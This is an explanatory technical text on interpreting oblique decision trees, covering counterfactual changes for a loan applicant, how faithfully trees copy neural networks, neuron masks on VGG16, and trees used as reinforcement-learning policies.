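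Suppose Cleo wants a margin of 1 on each feature. In the worst case, her income is 1 too low and her debt 1 too high, which lowers her score at the first split by 1 + 2 = 3 points, so she should aim for a score of 23. The shortest move is then 2.6 thousand more income and 5.2 thousand less debt, with a length of 5.81 instead of the 4.47 needed without a margin. The weights are useful here because they show how much each miss would lower her score.

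The exact method starts with an ordinary counterfactual and searches for a deviation from it, within the allowed margin, that would reverse the new decision. It adds a condition to rule out that deviation and repeats the search until none remains. A faster version requires every deviation within the margin to stay in one leaf. On a diabetes dataset, the faster version found larger changes than the exact method did, and the difference grew with the margin.

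### Changes that people can make

The smallest change that would alter the decision may be impossible in practice because features change together. Cleo can't gain 8 years in her job without waiting 8 years, and her income and debt will probably change in that time. If her income rises and her debt falls by 1 thousand each per year, she gains 3 points a year at each split. She will then pass the first split after three years and four months, well before she could pass the second. If she raises her income by changing employers, her years in the job go back to zero, which rules out the combination of 4 thousand more income and 8 more years.

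Parmentier and Vidal's method lets an analyst add links between features as constraints and set separate penalties for raising and lowering each feature. The analyst has to know the links, because the split weights don't contain them. A weight measures a feature's effect on the score when the other features stay the same, even if no one could change that feature alone.

The smallest changes that would alter a decision also tend to produce unusual people. Parmentier and Vidal counted a changed input as plausible if it resembled the most typical 90 per cent of cases with the wanted outcome. When they did not require plausibility, all the changed inputs passed on two of their eight datasets, between 25 and 55 per cent passed on five, and none passed on the credit card default data. Requiring it on the credit card data raised the average size of the change from 0.03 to 0.56. These forests used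 axis-aligned splits, so the figures may differ for oblique trees, but the cause is the same. A model's boundaries can be arbitrary in regions with few training cases, and a search for the smallest change will cross them there if that is the shortest route.

### Changing the prediction and changing the outcome

Even a feasible change is guaranteed to alter only the model's output. In the earlier two-sensor example, the rule x_1 − x_2 ≥ 0 identifies the class by removing noise. Readings of 3 and 4 give a score of −1, and the counterfactual raises the first by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5. Adjusting the sensors this way would reverse the prediction without changing the signal they measure.

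The same problem arises with predictions about people. In one case study, an oblique tree predicted the final grades of Portuguese secondary-school students. For one student predicted to fail, the smallest change that turned the prediction into a pass was having failed one class in the past instead of two. For the tree to predict the top grade, the student would also have needed plans for higher education and parents who both worked as teachers. The student can't undo a past failure, and the tree doesn't show that a parent's change of job would improve anyone's marks. The tree also misclassified 57 per cent of the students in the test set, so even its predictions from students' actual data were unreliable.

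Cleo's position is better in one respect, because the bank's tree makes the decision itself. If she repays 5 thousand and nothing else changes, the tree will approve her. We can't tell from the weights whether paying off that debt would make her more likely to repay the loan, because that is a causal question. The bank may also retrain the tree before she applies again. Maragno and colleagues show that a margin for missed targets doesn't protect against changes to the model. If debt's weight went from −2 to −2.4, even the safer plan, with an income of 42.6 and a debt of 9.8, would score only 19.1 at the first split, and Cleo would be refused again.

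## What an oblique tree explains when it imitates another model

In the examples so far, the tree itself made the decisions. Many researchers instead fit an oblique tree to a neural network that is too complicated to read, then study the tree to learn about the network. But even if they read the tree's weights correctly, the network may reach the same answers in a different way.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a tree reproduces the behaviour of the model it is meant to explain. For a tree T that copies a classifier f, the usual measure is

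fidelity = share of test inputs x for which T(x) = f(x).

If the outputs are numbers, the average error between them serves the same purpose.

Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares a model's outputs with the correct answers. If a network misclassifies 7 per cent of inputs and its copy misclassifies 8 per cent, they disagree on between 1 and 15 per cent of inputs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

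Even perfect fidelity doesn't show that the two models use the same features. For example, the bank records the same income twice, as I from the payslip and I′ from the tax return. If a network approves loans when I − 2D ≥ 20, a tree with the single split I′ − 2D ≥ 20 makes the same decision for every real applicant. Someone who reads the tree's weights correctly will still conclude that the network uses the income from the tax return, when it actually uses the income from the payslip.

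Changing I′ alone would reveal the mistake, but testing more real applicants would not. If Cleo's tax return showed an income of 50 instead of 40, her score in the tree would rise from 10 to 20 and the tree would approve her, but the network would still refuse her.

### Trees fitted to the inside of a network

Hada and colleagues used sparse oblique trees to study networks that classify images. The early layers turn an image's pixels into thousands of numbers called activations, each produced by a unit called a neuron. The final layers use these activations to choose a class. The researchers fitted a tree to only the final layers, so its features are activations, and each weight in a split corresponds to a neuron.

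The main experiment used VGG16, an image network, adapted to recognise 16 kinds of object, such as goldfish and school buses. The tree could use any of the 8,192 neurons in the last convolutional layer, which is the last layer that preserves information about positions in the image.

| Classifier using the activations | Splits | Neurons used | Test error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16's own final layers | none | 8,192 | 6.8 |
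| Sparse oblique tree | 19 | 1,366 | 7.9 |
| Sparser oblique tree | 15 | 408 | 9.6 |
| Axis-aligned tree (CART) | 690 | 619 | 21.2 |

They chose the tree with 19 splits as their copy of the network. They had trained it on the correct labels instead of the network's predictions, which made little difference because the network misclassified only 0.2 per cent of the training images. Judging from the test errors alone, the tree could agree with the network on anywhere from 85.3 to 98.9 per cent of new images. A chart comparing the two models' predictions shows almost complete agreement, so the true figure is probably near the top of that range.

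### Using the weights to control the network

Hada and colleagues then used the tree's weights to decide which neurons to switch off. Their method relies on the activations never being negative and the tree's thresholds being practically zero. Suppose a split gives one neuron a weight of 2 and another −1, and their activations are 3 and 4. The score is 6 − 4 = 2, so the image goes right. Setting the first activation to zero changes the score to −4, so the image goes left. Every other image would go left too, because no positive term remains.

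In general, setting all the neurons with positive weights to zero sends every image left, and zeroing those with negative weights sends every image right. The researchers also add a small positive amount to the neurons they keep, in case those are all already zero. To steer images to a particular class, they repeat this for each split on the path to that class's leaf. The resulting list of neurons to switch off is called a mask.

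A mask of this kind works in the tree by construction. The real test came when they applied the same masks to the activations inside VGG16 and let the network's own final layers choose the class:

| Purpose of the mask | Effect on VGG16 |
|---|---|
| Put every image in one chosen class | Worked for all 16 classes |
| Prevent a chosen class from being predicted | Usually worked, but some images stayed in the class |
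| Move one class into the class at the neighbouring leaf | Usually worked, but a small share of images went to other classes |

The results for all the test images appear as coloured grids without percentages, so exact success rates aren't available. The masks worked slightly better on the training images. Each mask depended on only about 200 of the 8,192 neurons. In a separate test, the researchers switched off every neuron the tree did not use, 83 per cent of the total, and the network's predictions hardly changed.

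They obtained similar results with LeNet5, a smaller network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where a mask needed about 40 of 800 neurons. The tree's test error was 1.67 per cent, nearly three times the network's 0.61 per cent, though they describe the two as very close. The tree must therefore disagree with the network on at least 106 of the 10,000 test digits.

### Why a mask tests more than a picture of the weights

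Hada and colleagues also display each split's weights as a grid of coloured dots. The grid describes only the tree and would look the same if the network worked differently, whereas a mask leads to a prediction about the network that can turn out to be wrong.

A copy can be sparse and fairly accurate without identifying the neurons that control the network's predictions. This was true of two other models. A sparse linear classifier trained on the same activations had a test error of 9.8 per cent, not far from the oblique tree's, and about the same share of zero weights. A picture of its weights might have looked just as convincing. But when the researchers used those weights to build masks that should put every image in one class, the masks failed for every class. Masks built from the axis-aligned tree also failed.

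The masks also test the copy on activations unlike those that real images produce. This matters because two models that agree on all real inputs can still use different features, as the tax return example shows. However, a network may behave oddly when hundreds of its neurons are off, so the experiment shows that these neurons can control the prediction, but not that the network normally relies on them.

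The masks also don't test the sizes of the weights. They depend only on whether each weight is positive, negative or zero, so a neuron with a weight of 0.5 is treated the same as one with a weight of 0.001. Their success supports using the signs to tell which neurons count for or against a class, but not using the sizes to rank the neurons. To test the ranking, a researcher could switch off neurons one at a time, starting with the largest weights, and check whether the prediction changes sooner than in some other order. It would also be useful to compare the masks with masks of the same size made of randomly chosen neurons. The published controls don't include this comparison, although the failed masks from other models partly serve the same purpose.

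Hada and colleagues acknowledge that correlated neurons could lead to different trees and different masks for the same network. They trained trees from five random starting points and got very similar results. They also checked the masks in the network itself, and argue that the masks therefore work whichever tree they came from. This is a good answer if the aim is to find some group of neurons that controls a class, but it doesn't show that the group is the only one.

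A further experiment suggests that the network itself learned to store information about each class in relatively few neurons, and that the small groups are not just a product of the sparsity penalty. The researchers mixed all the activations in a way that lost no information, then trained new trees on the mixtures. Without a strong penalty, the tree used all 8,192 mixtures and was as accurate as before. When a stronger penalty cut the number of mixtures to 335, the error rose to 11.3 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for the tree that used 408 of the original neurons.

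The researchers' interpretation of the tree's overall shape has less support. In the tree with 15 splits, ships, killer whales and coral reefs share a branch, and so do fire engines, sports cars and aircraft. The researchers suggest that the network partly recognises objects by their backgrounds, and might therefore misclassify a bald eagle standing on a road. This is plausible, but they did not test it with such pictures.

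### What a weight means when its feature has no name

A feature such as income has a known meaning, but nobody knows in advance what a given neuron in a network responds to. Hada and colleagues say that researchers have no systematic understanding of what such neurons represent. The weight a split gives a neuron shows which way that neuron pushes the decision, but a person can't connect this to anything in the image.

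Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, give each weight a location instead of a name. Each neuron in a convolutional layer can respond only to one patch of the image, called its receptive field. For every pixel p, they add up the sizes of the weights on all neurons whose patches include it:

density(p) = Σ |w_i|, over all neurons i whose receptive field contains p.

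The result is a map of where in the image a split gets its information.

One experiment replaced the final layers of a neural network with an oblique tree. The network was a version of LeNet with 400 neurons in its last convolutional layer, and the task was to classify Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, shoes and bags. The tree had 11 splits and a test error of 11.7 per cent, about one percentage point worse than the network. The best CART tree had 5,567 nodes and an error of 23.4 per cent. The oblique tree was much smaller, but its splits averaged about 117 non-zero weights each, so applying one by hand would be impractical.

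One split, which separates bags from sneakers, uses only 32 neurons. Its map is densest near the upper left of the picture, where a bag usually has a corner and a shoe has empty space. Both the network and the tree had mistaken one unusually shaped bag, which lacked that corner, for a shoe. When the researchers drew the corner in, both models classified the picture correctly.

Like a mask, this edit tested a prediction about the network that could have proved wrong, and it has the advantage of changing something a person can see. But the test used only one picture. The map is coarse because each of these neurons covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the standard LeNet design, about a third of the image. The map shows only which part of the image the neurons respond to, and the researchers proposed that they detect a corner there.

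The problem of units also affects the map. Doubling a neuron's activations and halving the weights that later layers give it would leave the network's predictions unchanged, but the neuron's patch would look half as important on the map. Standardised weights would avoid this.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán call the tree "approximately functionally equivalent" to the layers it replaces, meaning that both give the same or nearly the same predictions on the training and test data. They do not require agreement on other inputs, because real images are only a tiny part of all possible images. This standard is reasonable if the tree will only classify real images. But it does not solve the problem of the two income figures when the tree is used to explain the network, so masks and edited pictures are still necessary.

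### Trees that copy control systems

Researchers also fit oblique trees to policies, which are rules for choosing an action from the current state of a system, such as a vehicle's position and speed. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers can therefore judge a tree that copies a policy by its fidelity (how closely its actions match the policy's) or its performance (how much reward it collects).

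In *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) found that recordings of a successful policy make poor training data. A network that is good at balancing a pole keeps it almost upright, so the recordings rarely show what to do when it tilts. They therefore let an imperfect tree control the system for a while and recorded the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached. They added these examples to the data, trained new trees, and repeated the process, keeping the tree that earned the most reward. Shallow trees solved all seven of their tasks. Landing a simulated spacecraft, a task with eight features, took an oblique tree of depth 2, which has at most three splits and 24 weights.

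Engelhardt and colleagues' trees often earned more reward than the networks they had learned from. This makes the trees more useful in practice, but they are less certain guides to the networks, because a tree that outperforms a network must act differently in some situations. The researchers also train ten oblique trees each time and keep the best, because the results vary greatly with the random starting splits. The weights in the chosen tree therefore depend partly on chance. The researchers say that oblique splits make a tree harder to interpret. A follow-up, *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test* (2024), took the method from simulations to a real robotic task.

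*ORCAID*, published in July 2026, measures fidelity and performance separately on nine simulated tasks. Its trees handle continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, by putting a linear formula in each leaf. The paper warns that a smaller average error in the actions does not always bring more reward, because small deviations can build up and lead the system into different states. In a task where a car must gain enough momentum to climb out of a valley, two rules with a total of 16 weights and conditions earned as much reward as the original network.

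The paper also interprets the weights of a tree for a swimming robot with three linked segments. The tree has one split:

0.2a_1 + 0.7a_2 + 0.2v_x − 0.6v_y + 0.2u_1 > 0.4,

where a_1 and a_2 are the angles of the two joints, v_x and v_y are the velocities of the robot's tip, and u_1 is the speed at which the first joint turns. Since a_2 has the largest positive weight and v_y the largest negative one, the researchers conclude that the split picks out moments when the robot is folded and moving upwards slowly, possibly while it pushes itself forward. They describe the other side of the split as a recovery phase, in which both motors apply negative torque.

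The published formulas only partly support this description. If all the features are zero, the split sends the robot to the recovery side, where the formula for the first motor gives a positive torque of 0.4. The description may fit many of the states the robot reaches, but it doesn't follow from the weights alone.

The researchers did later test the network. The robot is symmetrical, so a good policy should treat mirror-image positions alike. They reversed the sign of one or more weights in a rule's conditions, such as the one on a_2, and made the network follow the mirrored rule wherever it applied. In 61 per cent of their trials with the swimmer, at least one mirrored rule increased the reward, by up to 4.2 per cent. Rules from axis-aligned trees did almost as well, increasing the reward in 56 per cent of trials, by up to 3.3 per cent. The rules can therefore help to find weaknesses in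 a network. Unlike the masks for VGG16, mirrored rules don't test whether the researchers interpreted the weights correctly, because a mirrored rule could raise the reward whether or not the original split marks a forward push.

### Training the tree as the model

Engelhardt and colleagues point out that their finished trees can control a system without the original network. Anyone who uses them this way doesn't need to know how the network worked, so doubts about how well the trees copy it don't matter. The same applies to Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's hybrid if it replaces the original network, although its convolutional layers remain as hard to understand as before.

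*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, published in April 2026, trains the tree itself as the policy from the start. The researchers replace splits with probabilities during training, as the gradient methods described earlier do, but gradually move the probabilities towards 0 or 1 so that the tree loses less accuracy when they convert them back to splits. They then remove unnecessary splits. Their tree began with 9,216 adjustable numbers and ended as the single split on the condition of steel girders described earlier.

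In 1,000 simulated lifetimes, this one-split policy cost an average of 1,594 units per girder element, 3.5 per cent more than a neural network's 1,541. In a second set of simulations, it cost 1,591, compared with 1,759 and 2,133 for two conventional ways of planning repairs. The tree was also easy to edit. The researchers added a rule that an agency might require, to rehabilitate any girder with more than 10 per cent of its length in the worst condition, and the average cost fell to 1,561. (The costs vary so much between simulations that a drop of this size could be due to chance.)

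| Tree | Relation to a neural network | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft landing, Engelhardt and colleagues | Copy | Up to 3 splits | Solved the task |
| Car in a valley, *ORCAID* | Copy | 2 rules | Same reward as the network |
| Bridge maintenance | Trained directly | 1 split | 3.5 per cent higher cost than a network |

Training the tree directly removes the gap between the tree and the network, but people can still misread the tree. The bridge researchers' summary would allow only maintenance for some girders that their rule assigns to repair. They are civil engineers, so they made this mistake despite knowing the subject. They do not report asking bridge managers to check their interpretation, and they say that bridge owners would have to examine the assumptions about costs and deterioration before using the policy.

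Outside experts did not check the interpretation of the swimming robot either. For *ORCAID*, six language models rated how understandable the rules were and usually rated them higher than axis-aligned trees. The paper leaves a survey of people to future work. Such ratings measure how clear a rule seems, whereas an expert on swimming robots could have judged whether the interpretation about pushing and recovery was true.

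Training a tree directly is also harder than training it to copy a network. A network can supply the right action for any state, which makes copying an ordinary classification problem, whereas a tree trained by trial and error learns only from rewards. Kohler, Akrour and Preux note in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* that most research on trees for such tasks still relies on imitating neural networks. They show that training a tree directly to balance reward against interpretability amounts to training a policy that can observe only part of its situation, which is generally a much harder problem.
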